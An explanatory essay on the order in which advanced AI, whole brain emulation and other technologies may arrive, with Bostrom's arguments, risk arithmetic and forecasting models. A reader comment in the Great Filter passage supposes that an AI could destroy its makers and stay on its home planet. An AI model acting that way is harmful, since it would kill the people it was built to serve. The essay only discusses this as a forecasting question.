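# The order of arrival of advanced AI and other transformative technologies

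## What does it mean for one technology to arrive before another, and why would it matter?

Advanced AI, which many researchers and companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. It is one of several technologies, most of them unfinished, that could change how people work, fight and govern themselves, and nobody can be sure in what order they will arrive. Since the early 2000s, a small literature, much of it by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, has argued that the order matters a good deal for how safely the world handles them all, and that governments and funders may be able to change it.

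### The technologies

AI's closest rival is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a functional model of it on a computer. Bostrom described the likely procedure in an article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, engineers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer would run the result. Bostrom thought this would require very sophisticated equipment but no deep new theory.

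A program can act like a particular person without being an emulation of them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory through the same causal trace as the original brain, or report that there was none. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense", but he reserves the word emulation for a copy of the architecture that produced the behavior.

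Human cognitive enhancement means raising human intelligence by genetic, drug or neural-interface methods. A large quantum computer would use quantum states to do certain calculations far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. The best-known example is factoring the large numbers used in much of today's encryption. Fusion power is electricity generated by joining light atomic nuclei, the reaction that heats the sun. Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing with atomic precision. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes its advanced form as a "fairly general assembler", a device that builds a wide range of structures atom by atom from a design, feedstock and energy.

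### Rivals, and technologies that only share the calendar

A race between technologies is about whether AI, emulation or something else works first, regardless of who builds it. The term "AI race" usually refers to companies or countries competing to build the same technology. If OpenAI reaches advanced AI before Google, or the United States before China, that determines who controls the technology and perhaps how carefully it was built, but in either case AI arrives before the other technologies. The two kinds of race can affect each other when a developer who is behind on one technology considers switching to another.

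Only some of the technologies, such as whole brain emulation, would compete with AI to do the same work. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes emulations that could replace human labor in almost every economic niche and that, being software, would cost little to copy. Advanced AI fits nearly the same description. Whichever came first would take over much of the work that might have funded the other's development.

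Fusion plants and quantum computers would not reduce the demand for machine thinking. Fusion would probably increase it by providing cheap electricity to run the machines. Cognitive enhancement is a less clear case, because smarter people could do some of the same work as AI. But Bostrom, in The Conversation, doubts that enhancement would let people keep up with machines, because the limits of a computer are far above those of any biological cortex. He expects enhancement to bring AI sooner, since smarter people would also be better computer scientists.

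Even if AI and another technology arrive in the same period, their order can matter if one changes how dangerous the other is. Nanotechnology is the standard example. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that, unless AIs can do more or less anything, the date of each later technology depends a good deal on how hard it is to develop, which few people have tried to work out. The paper therefore cautions against assuming that nanotechnology would follow advanced AI within days, which would make the gap between them hardly worth discussing.

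### What counts as arrival

In the plainest sense, a technology arrives when someone first shows that it works. Affordable use comes later, and economic dominance later still, if at all. A fusion reactor might produce more power than it draws for a few minutes, years before a fusion plant sells power at a price utilities will pay, and decades before fusion supplies most of a country's electricity.

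The choice of milestone can reverse the order. Suppose a laboratory runs the first human emulation at a tenth of normal speed and a cost of a billion dollars, and two years later a company demonstrates advanced AI at a few dollars an hour. Emulation arrived two years earlier if the milestone is first demonstration, but AI arrived first if the milestone is affordable use. Emulation may never arrive if the milestone is economic dominance.

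Even identifying a first demonstration requires a threshold for what counts, and for AI there are several. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. One, common in expert surveys, is a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another is defined by measurable effects on the whole economy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. By that measure, the systems of October 2025 fell short on many core abilities, though they were already far ahead of people on some tasks.

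Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that only specialists once used the term AGI, and that its meaning has since shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition, test or threshold behind either remark. The label once had legal force as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it no longer does. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

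A fixed test is of limited help in dating the arrival of AI, because scores can depend on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. So one person could date the arrival of AI to 2026, while another could still be waiting years later for a visible change in the growth of whole economies, even if they agreed on all the facts.

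The arrival of emulation is also hard to define, though less so. Bostrom expects a cruder process to produce a distorted, "human-ish" copy of a mind before anyone makes a faithful one, and it is unclear whether that would count. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum standard for calling something an emulation and treat its faithfulness separately, as a matter of degree. They also write that their field has no agreed way to measure success. This ambiguity matters little for now, because as of September 2025 no method had recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, at the level of single cells and single electrical spikes.

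### Why anyone would want to change the order

In *Existential Risks*, a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could end humanity. People can still affect how fast various technologies develop, and so perhaps the order in which they arrive, though Bostrom added that how far "we" can do this depends on who "we" are. He gave the name "differential technological development" to the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

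The paper's examples are mostly about defense. In biotechnology, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before new biological weapons. In nanotechnology, defensive systems should be in place before many independent powers have the means to attack. A development that helps attack and defense equally does not improve security, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he answered the objection that steering technological development is futile if every feasible technology will eventually be built. He was willing to grant that they all will be, as long as research continues. But it still matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then.

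From this he drew what he called a preferred order of arrival. His main example, which he had already given in 2002, compares nanotechnology with superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on defenses, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate protection from them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The world therefore faces the risks of superintelligence in either order, but faces the full risks of nanotechnology only if nanotechnology comes first. Bostrom noted one exception in 2002. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan and copy brains, so someone who wants brain emulation to arrive before AI might want nanotechnology early.

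This reasoning favors hurrying superintelligence only if the risk from superintelligence itself is the same whenever it arrives. Bostrom thought that risk would fall over the decades, mainly because researchers would have more time to work on the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. To compare delay with haste, he distinguished state risks from step risks. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a state risk comes from remaining in some condition and accumulates with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. The usual example is building the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risk, so it is worthwhile only if the extra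 time makes the step safer.

Bostrom judged that the state risk was low, so a decade's delay would add little danger. Kenzi Amodei disagreed, in a conversation that Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts summarized in *Superintelligence 27*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Amodei's argument starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of a civilization that has spread among them. At least one step between a bare star and such a civilization must therefore be very hard. People call this step the Great Filter. If humanity has already passed it, it poses no danger. But on at least one way of reasoning about observers, it more likely lies ahead, because a universe in which the early steps are easy has many more observers at humanity's stage. The filter is probably not a runaway AI, since an AI that spread through space would be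 as visible as a civilization that did. Amodei concluded that dangers arising before AI, including ones nobody has thought of, deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them, and AI somewhat less.

One reader commented under the same notes that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay on its home planet, so the lack of any sign of aliens does not rule out AI as the filter. Another thought that the known risks, even combined, are too mild to be much of a filter, which makes it more likely that the filter is in the past. Amodei's argument also depends on a way of reasoning about observers that philosophers still dispute. The argument seems too fragile to settle the matter, but it is a fair reason not to assume that waiting has no downside.

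Amodei also objected to Bostrom's view that the world probably has enough computing power for its other needs and would lose little if hardware improved more slowly. He argued that people in the 1800s could have thought the same about machines, and people in the 1960s about computers. They would have been wrong, with no way of knowing it at the time. The same problem applies to slowing any general-purpose technology, because some of the lost benefits would come from uses that nobody can list yet.

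All of this counts future generations equally with the living. Bostrom conceded that somebody who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because nearly all of them will die within a century unless some new technology prevents it. Grace added that once there is a modest chance of greatly extending lives by some particular means, such a person should become careful again, because people alive today would then have long lives to lose.

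### Emulation first, or AI first?

Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that the most attractive path might be to enhance human cognition first, so that more competent people would manage the arrival of machine intelligence, even if it then came somewhat sooner. But he compared emulation and AI in the most detail, and considered three supposed advantages of having emulation first.

One supposed advantage of an emulation over a designed AI is that people have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. But that experience is of ordinary minds, and an emulation would probably not stay ordinary for long once its owners began to modify it. Engineers could also design an AI from the start to be understandable. Another supposed advantage is that an emulation would inherit human motives. But an emulation accurate enough to do its job well might not be accurate enough to preserve those motives,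 and human motives are not that reassuring anyway.

The remaining advantage is a slower takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones. Emulations might use computing power less efficiently than AI, which would leave less spare hardware for a sudden expansion. They might also improve mainly in speed and number. A slow takeoff would give people time to react, but many competing powers would also be more likely to end up with the technology, which Bostrom was wary of.

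Grace doubted that emulation would be slower. A comment under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from an earlier week of the same group, gives the reason. Most technologies improve step by step because people design them that way, whereas emulation copies a finished design that nobody understands. The comment compares this to an advanced civilization keeping its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby. Better lockpicks would produce no nanotechnology for years, and then all of it at once. This seems a real weakness in the case for emulation, because a jump would remove the benefit that a slow takeoff is supposed to provide.

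The order also affects how many dangerous transitions the world would have to survive. Mature AI would make emulation obsolete for almost every purpose except preserving particular people, so a world that built AI first would face only one. A world that built emulation first would still go on to build AI, because emulation would not make it obsolete, and would therefore face two.

An invented example shows how the sum works. Say that going straight to AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries only 4%, and it leaves the world better prepared, so that the later move to AI carries 7%. The world meets that 7% only if it has come through the first transition, which has a probability of 96%. The total is

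0.04 + (0.96 × 0.07) = 0.107, or 10.7%.

In this example, the emulation-first path is slightly riskier overall, even though emulation is safer than AI and makes the later AI transition safer. The two paths would be equally risky if the later AI risk fell from 10% to 6.25%. More generally, if *a* is the risk of going straight to AI and *e* is the risk of the emulation transition, emulation first is safer only when the later AI risk is below (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). If *e* is at least as large as *a*, emulation first cannot be safer, however much the later AI risk falls.

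Bostrom thought emulations might lower the later AI risk in several ways. Because they would already be fast and numerous, a new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. Emulations of unusually able people might also be better at solving the control problem. And emulations would give the leader more time to think. A group six months ahead of its nearest competitor that ran cooperative, patient emulations at 100,000 times human speed would have 50,000 years of thinking time before anyone caught up. The later AI risk might then fall far below 6.25%. But this example assumes very fast hardware and a leader who uses the lead to work on safety, and Bostrom concluded that it is very unclear whether the total risk would be higher or lower with emulation first than with AI first.

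The example also leaves out the risk of waiting. If the emulation-first path means ten more years without a superintelligence to guard against other disasters, and those disasters have a 0.1% chance each year, the total risk rises from 10.7% to about 11.6%. If Amodei is right that the dangers before AI are worse than they look, and the yearly chance is 1%, the total is about 19%, and the risk from those ten years is nearly as large as the risk from the two transitions combined.

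Even if it would be better for emulation to come before AI, promoting emulation would not guarantee that order. It would raise emulation's hazard rate, the chance per year that it arrives if it has not arrived yet, but it might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was probably more dangerous than other AI. As Grace summarizes his position, promoting emulation looks better to a person who is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem, is not very worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or many competing powers, expects emulation and AI to come at about the same time, and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late. Grace's last note on the chapter warns about brittle arguments, in which many detailed steps each have to hold. The invented example supports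 her warning, because lowering the later AI risk from 7% to 6%, a difference nobody could measure, would make emulation first the safer path.

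## What determines which technology arrives first?

Which of two technologies arrives first depends on how likely each is to arrive in a given year, how many steps remain for each, and whether the same causes would speed up or delay both. The small probability models below illustrate these effects. Their rates are round numbers, not forecasts.

### Two constant rates

The simplest model gives each technology a constant hazard rate. Say that AI's rate is *a* = 0.2 a year and a rival's is *b* = 0.02 a year. The mean wait is one divided by the rate, so it is 5 years for AI and 50 years for the rival. (A rate of 0.2 a year means an 18% chance of arrival in the first year, slightly less than 20%, because the rate applies only for as long as AI has not arrived.)

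On any day before either has arrived, AI is ten times as likely as the rival to arrive that day. The same ratio holds every day, so the rival's overall chance of coming first is *b* / (*a* + *b*), which here is

0.02 / (0.2 + 0.02) = 0.091, or 9.1%.

If two technologies each arrive at a constant rate, one that is ten times further away on average still comes first about one time in eleven, because a constant rate puts a lot of probability on early dates. A technology with a mean wait of 50 years has a 9.5% chance of arriving within five years and an even chance of arriving within 35.

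A constant rate also implies that nothing people learn or build shortens the expected wait. If the rival has not arrived after 30 years, its expected wait is still 50 years. That may be roughly right for a discovery that depends on one lucky idea, but it is plainly wrong for most large engineering projects.

Another problem is that nobody knows the rates. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AI without assuming a known rate. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, he treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and lowers his estimate of that chance after each failed year. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial after *N* failures at 1 / (*N* + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years since AI research began as a field in 1956, which gave a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and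 20% by 2036.

Davidson thought that too high, because the rule implies that in 1956 AI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Starting instead from a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gave a 4% chance by 2036. These figures are from 2021 and deliberately exclude all evidence of what AI systems could already do, so they are of little use as forecasts now. A long record of failure is still evidence of a low hazard rate, but the strength of that evidence depends on what one believed at the start.

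### Steps that have to come one after another

Now suppose the rival needs five steps, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, and each can begin only when the previous one is finished. Each step takes 10 years on average, so the rival's mean wait is still 50 years. AI's rate is still 0.2 a year.

The rival finishes its first step before AI arrives with a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third. If it does, AI's rate is the same as before, so the second step is the same contest over again. The rival has to win it five times in a row:

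(0.1 / 0.3)⁵ = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Requiring five steps instead of one lowers the rival's chance of arriving first by a factor of about 22, even though its average arrival time is still 50 years. The five steps are unlikely to all go quickly. Usually some are fast and others slow, so the total tends to be closer to 50 years than it would be with a single step. The rival's chance of arriving within five years falls from 9.5% to about 0.02%.

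The table keeps the rival's mean wait at 50 years and changes only the number of steps.

| Steps left | Rate of each step, per year | Standard deviation of the wait | Chance of arriving before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 years | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 35 years | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 22 years | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 16 years | 0.1% |

As the number of steps increased, the rival's wait would approach a fixed 50 years. In that limit, the rival could arrive first only if AI took longer than 50 years, which has a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

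Average arrival dates alone are a weak guide to the order. A rival with two steps left, each with a rate of 0.1 a year, has an 11% chance of arriving first and a mean wait of 20 years. The single-step rival has nearly the same chance, 9%, even though its mean wait is 50 years. Predicting the order requires the whole spread of possible dates, especially the early ones.

Astronomers and biologists have used the same arithmetic to think about the origin of intelligent life. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) sets out a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, in which life must pass through a series of steps while its planet remains habitable. If *n* of the steps are hard, meaning that each would usually take much longer than the time available, the chance of completing them all by time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Halving the time therefore cuts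 the chance of completing five hard steps by a factor of 32. Easy steps use up some of the time but do not add to the exponent. For a technology, a six-month delivery should therefore not count as a step in the same way as an unsolved scientific problem.

When the five-step rival comes first, it is usually because AI is late. The rival then arrives after about 17 years on average, more than three times AI's mean wait, compared with about 4.5 years for the single-step rival when it comes first. The 0.4% figure is therefore very sensitive to uncertainty about AI's rate. If there is a 90% chance that AI's rate is 0.2 and a 10% chance that it is 0.02 because researchers have missed some deep obstacle, the five-step rival's chance of arriving first rises more than tenfold, to 4.4%. The single-step rival's chance rises only from 9.1% to 13.2%. A deliberate pause in AI development would also help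 a many-step rival by making AI late.

The number of steps is also partly the forecaster's choice. Dividing the rival's remaining 50 years of work into three steps gives 1.2%, and dividing it into ten gives 0.1%. Real steps overlap, and a new method sometimes lets researchers skip one.

A related complaint is that multiplying the probabilities of many requirements makes it hard for a forecast to reach a high probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this method, and its authors admit this. They reply that the method is not pessimistic in itself, since it gives about 41% for 2100, and that their low number for 2043 comes from the tight deadline. For instance, they put the chance that somebody invents the necessary algorithms at 60% by 2043 and 85% by 2100. This seems to answer only part of the complaint. A later deadline does raise every factor, but a forecaster who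 splits one requirement into two also has to raise the probability of each part to keep the product the same, which is easy to forget.

Davidson tried a version of his model in which AI requires several achievements in sequence. This lowered the chance of success in the first decades after 1956 but had little effect on the chance by 2036, because the model made no assumption about how many of the achievements were complete by 2020. Only the unfinished steps affect which technology arrives first, and they are hard to count until they are finished.

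### Components that people can develop at the same time

The pieces of a technology can often be developed in parallel. If the same five pieces of work, each still completed at a rate of 0.1 a year, all start today, the technology arrives when the last one is finished. Its mean wait falls from 50 years to about 23, and its chance of arriving before AI rises from 0.4% to 4.8%.

The mean is still more than twice the 10 years that any one component takes on average, because the technology cannot arrive until the slowest of the five, the bottleneck, is finished. Finishing another component early does not bring the technology forward unless it frees people or money for the bottleneck.

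Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) applied this reasoning to whole brain emulation. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws each unknown quantity at random from a range of plausible values and calculates the result. Sandberg assumed that emulation needs enough computing power to simulate a brain at adequate resolution, a project that can afford that computing power, technology that can scan a whole human brain at that resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

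The model chose its values as follows.

- **Resolution.** Nobody knew how fine a simulation has to be, so each run drew a level of detail at random, centered on a detailed model of the electrical behavior of neurons. The level determined how much computing power the run needed.
- **Budget.** The project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, and each tenfold range was equally likely.
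- **Hardware.** Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of historical data on computing power per dollar, so that growth eventually leveled off. Hardware was ready when the budget could buy enough of it.
- **Scanning.** Serious work began at a random date within the next 30 years. Success then took about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
- **Neuroscience.** This work started on the same date as scanning, but with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg found it the hardest part to estimate.

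Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Emulation arrived in a run once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. In 20% of the runs, computing power leveled off too soon and emulation never arrived. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. The chance of arrival before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last component to be ready in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

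The last component to arrive also affects how much warning the world gets and how many emulations can run at first. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably have emulated the brains of smaller animals years earlier, giving the world plenty of warning. At arrival, a million dollars would buy at most one human emulation running at normal speed. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, with far more computing power available than one emulation needs. In some model runs where this happens, a million dollars would buy billions of emulations, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such extreme cases. Some of Bostrom's readers feared that emulation would bring a sudden jump of this kind.

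When Sandberg used an older set of computing data, the median moved to 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51% of the runs, and neuroscience replaced hardware as the most common bottleneck. When he replaced the S-curve with steady exponential growth, the median was 2115. Sandberg wrote that such changes do not alter the conclusions drastically. That may be true of his main conclusion, that emulation could go from very unlikely to important within a few decades, but the changes seem to matter for the order of arrival, because the choice of curve moved the median by 51 years. He described the inputs as "the author's own guesses" and advised readers to treat the predictions with great caution.

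The model is now mainly of historical interest. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the summary of a project that surveyed the field, identifies experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. In Sandberg's scheme, that would make neuroscience the component most likely to arrive last, with scanning perhaps a closer second than he expected. In the project's full report, Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers very rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. Even when they do, passive recordings often fit several models of the brain equally well, and researchers have to stimulate particular neurons and observe the response to choose between them.

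According to the summary, the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. A map of a human brain would be roughly a thousand times the size of a map of a mouse brain, and at that pace, capacity would take 43 years to grow a thousandfold.

Hardware still matters. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits for simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of the connections between chips. Sandberg's model counted only processing power, because he expected storage to be sufficient many years before processing power was.

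Treating the components as parallel is also too simple. Better scans would speed up neuroscience, and better neuroscience would help people decide what to scan for. Sandberg acknowledged this, but the model left it out. Some work also has to happen in sequence. A careful team would want a working model of a mouse before it scanned a human brain, so a realistic estimate for emulation probably lies between the parallel and the serial model.

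### Money, and the speed of experiments

A technology's hazard rate depends on how many people work on it and with what resources. More spending raises the rate, though usually less than proportionally. Davidson included these diminishing returns in some versions of the model by defining a trial as a given percentage increase in all the work done so far. If a trial is a 1% increase, a field that has put in 10,000 researcher-years needs 100 more to complete its next trial, while a field that has put in 100,000 needs 1,000 more. A field with a constant workforce therefore completes fewer trials each year.

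The choice of what counts as a trial had a large effect on Davidson's 2021 estimates. The central estimate of the chance of AI by 2036 was 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a percentage increase in researcher-years, and 15% when it was a percentage increase in computing power. The estimates rose because Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing to grow quickly. On this view, the size of a field matters less than how fast it is growing relative to its past.

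A small field can grow quickly at little cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a few hundred more would double the workforce. It is harder to say whether that would be enough for brain emulation to arrive before advanced AI, because the extra effort would have to speed up every remaining step.

Extra funding also has diminishing returns when a project is waiting for a trend to continue, such as the falling price of computing power. Suppose emulation lacks only hardware, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. A project with ten times the budget can then start about 6.6 years sooner. To gain another 6.6 years, it needs a hundred times the original budget.

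Some delays cannot be shortened by spending more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted online in 2026, asks how soon a human emulation could follow if advanced AI arrived tomorrow and took over the design and analysis. More money would speed up imaging, because a scan in three months needs about four times as many microscopes as a scan in a year. But the chemical preparation of the tissue takes several weeks regardless of the budget, and neurons grown for experiments need months to mature. Tests on mice would have to come first, since scanning destroys the brain and a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan the same brain again. The memo estimates that an emulation would take at least about six months, and more likely over a year. These estimates are rough and were made with a good deal of help from a language model. The case for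 some minimum is stronger than the case for any particular figure, because it rests mainly on how long chemical reactions and cell growth take.

A step with a minimum duration has a hazard rate of zero until that time has passed. The constant-rate model assumes the step could succeed from the first day, so it overstates the rival's chance of a very early win. AI research also has unavoidable delays, such as building a data center. But many AI experiments consist of running a program, so a laboratory with more computers can run more of them at once. Researchers who have to grow cells, breed animals or build a reactor have fewer ways to catch up.

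### How far cost trends can predict the order

A technology can be demonstrated later than its rival and still become cheap first. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells found their first practical use, on a satellite. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that nuclear electricity then became two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013.

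Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far into the future one can extend such trends. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is the shock. Shocks accumulate in this model, so after a bad year the cost continues from the new, higher level rather than tending to return to its old path.

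If a forecast looks *τ* years ahead and uses the last *m* yearly changes, its expected squared error is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from misjudging the trend, which adds more error each year. For a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the sum is 20 + 80, so most of the error comes from misjudging the trend. With 33 yearly changes, the sum falls to about 20 + 12.

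To test the formula, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies as if from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. They based each forecast on the five previous yearly changes and compared it with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs.

The same method gives the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. In their example, solar modules start at three times the cost of a competitor whose cost does not fall on average. If solar's cost falls by about 10% a year, the two costs are expected to cross after 11 years, when each technology is equally likely to be cheaper. If the competitor's cost is as volatile as solar's, their formula gives solar only about a 71% chance of being cheaper after 20 years. The order therefore remains uncertain long after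 the expected crossing, even with a clear trend and decades of data.

Extrapolating past costs works for technologies whose costs are already falling. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs showed no clear decline. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. A technology that does not yet exist has no price to extrapolate, and nobody can be sure whether its cost will fall. A forecaster can extrapolate the cost of one component, such as computing or brain scanning, but the resulting date matters for the technology's arrival only if that component is the bottleneck.

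Within these limits, extrapolating trends has produced better forecasts than modelers' judgment. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, from nine teams that model energy and the economy. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Way and colleagues attribute part of the error to limits that the modelers had built in, such as a floor on costs.

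Which technology arrives first may depend partly on whether spending can change a cost trend. Under a generalized form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of spending. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production rises, so a government that buys more of a technology makes it cheaper sooner. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law because they expect more effort to bring more progress, but they note that production may only correlate with the real causes of falling costs, such as research.

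The two laws, one based on time and the other on production, forecast about equally well. Production of a successful technology tends to grow exponentially for decades, so time and production rise together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Thousands of tested forecasts therefore do little to help a government judge whether a subsidy would change which technology arrives first, even if they are good at predicting what happens when nobody intervenes.

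Smooth trends can also hide sudden progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million records of electronic components on sale. Across 29 capabilities, they found 63 periods in which the best products improved by more than about a quarter each year, and 49 of these periods lasted only one year. Their predictions of the next jump were worse when they added 20 market indicators, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers, than when they used only the capability's own history.

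A technology may therefore cross a required threshold years before or after the date on the trend line. The same pattern may not hold for early research, because components in a catalog are finished products and some of the jumps may reflect when companies chose to release them. Still, the jumps are a reason to treat dates estimated from smooth curves as rough.

### Causes that move both dates

The same event can hurry or delay both technologies, but in the models so far the two arrival dates are independent. Farmer and Lafond also assume independence when they compare costs. Brain emulation and AI both depend on computing, and increasingly on the same kind. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how brain simulation has moved from specialized supercomputers to graphics processors, the chips that also train and run most AI.

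A shared input changes the odds of which technology arrives first only to the extent that it speeds up one more than the other. If cheaper chips double both hazard rates, from 0.2 to 0.4 for AI and from 0.02 to 0.04 for the rival, both technologies arrive in half the time on average, but the rival's chance of coming first is still 0.04 / 0.44, or 9.1%. The five-step rival's chance is also unchanged, as long as every step speeds up equally. If the rival's bottleneck is data, cheaper chips may help only AI. With AI's rate at 0.4 and the rival's still at 0.02, the rival's chance falls to 4.8%.

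Treating the arrival dates of AI and a rival technology as independent can badly distort a forecast. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the fast one, the arrival rates are 0.2 for AI and 0.02 for the rival. In the slow one, perhaps after a long depression, both rates are a tenth of that. The rival's chance of coming first is 9.1% in either future, and so 9.1% overall. But if one expert estimates the range of dates for AI, another does the same for the rival, and somebody combines the two as if they were independent, half the combinations pair a fast technology with a slow one, which cannot happen here. When AI is slow and the rival is fast, the rival has a 50% chance of coming first. The combined estimate is therefore about 17%, nearly double the correct figure.

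The same mistake can affect the earlier estimate that a 10% chance of slow AI raises the five-step rival's odds to 4.4%. That estimate holds if AI alone is slow, for example because its main method stops improving. *Transformative AGI by 2043* mentions wars, pandemics and depressions that could delay AI for decades, but these would probably delay emulation as well. If they slowed both technologies tenfold, the rival's chance would stay at 0.4%.

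Shared shocks also make the order of costs more predictable. If a rise in the price of silicon makes two technologies more expensive by the same percentage, the ratio between their costs does not change. Farmer and Lafond's formula, which assumes independent costs, therefore understates the chance that the cheaper technology stays cheaper.

A scarce input can instead push the arrival dates apart. The 2026 memo estimates that running one human emulation in real time would require 10,000 to 40,000 chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100, a data-center processor, mainly because of the memory needed to store the state of every synapse. An emulation project would have to compete with AI companies for those chips. If the companies outbid it, an AI boom would bring AI closer and delay emulation, even if the chip supply was growing quickly.

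## How does competition between developers affect the choice of route?

The previous section treated hazard rates as fixed, but they depend partly on what developers choose to work on. A company that wants human-level machine intelligence could pursue it by several routes, such as larger machine learning systems, a new kind of learning algorithm or brain emulation. If it has no rivals, it can take the route that is shortest on average, but in a race it needs the route that gives it the best chance of finishing first, which may be a different one. Economists have studied this choice mainly for firms that compete for patents or for a market.

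### Races with only one route

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modeled identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, and a larger payment buys a higher hazard rate. The first to finish takes the whole prize. If a firm's rate is *h* and its rivals' rates add up to *a*, its chance of winning is *h* / (*a* + *h*), the same formula that gave the order of arrival for two technologies with constant rates.

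An extra competitor lowers every other firm's chance of winning, so if at least two firms are already competing, each spends less. The invention still arrives sooner on average, because more firms are trying. For example, two firms that each have a success rate of 0.2 a year have a combined rate of 0.4, and the mean wait is 2.5 years. If a third firm joins and all three cut back to 0.16, the combined rate is 0.48 and the mean wait is about 2.1 years. Loury also concluded that firms invest more than is best for society, because each ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances.

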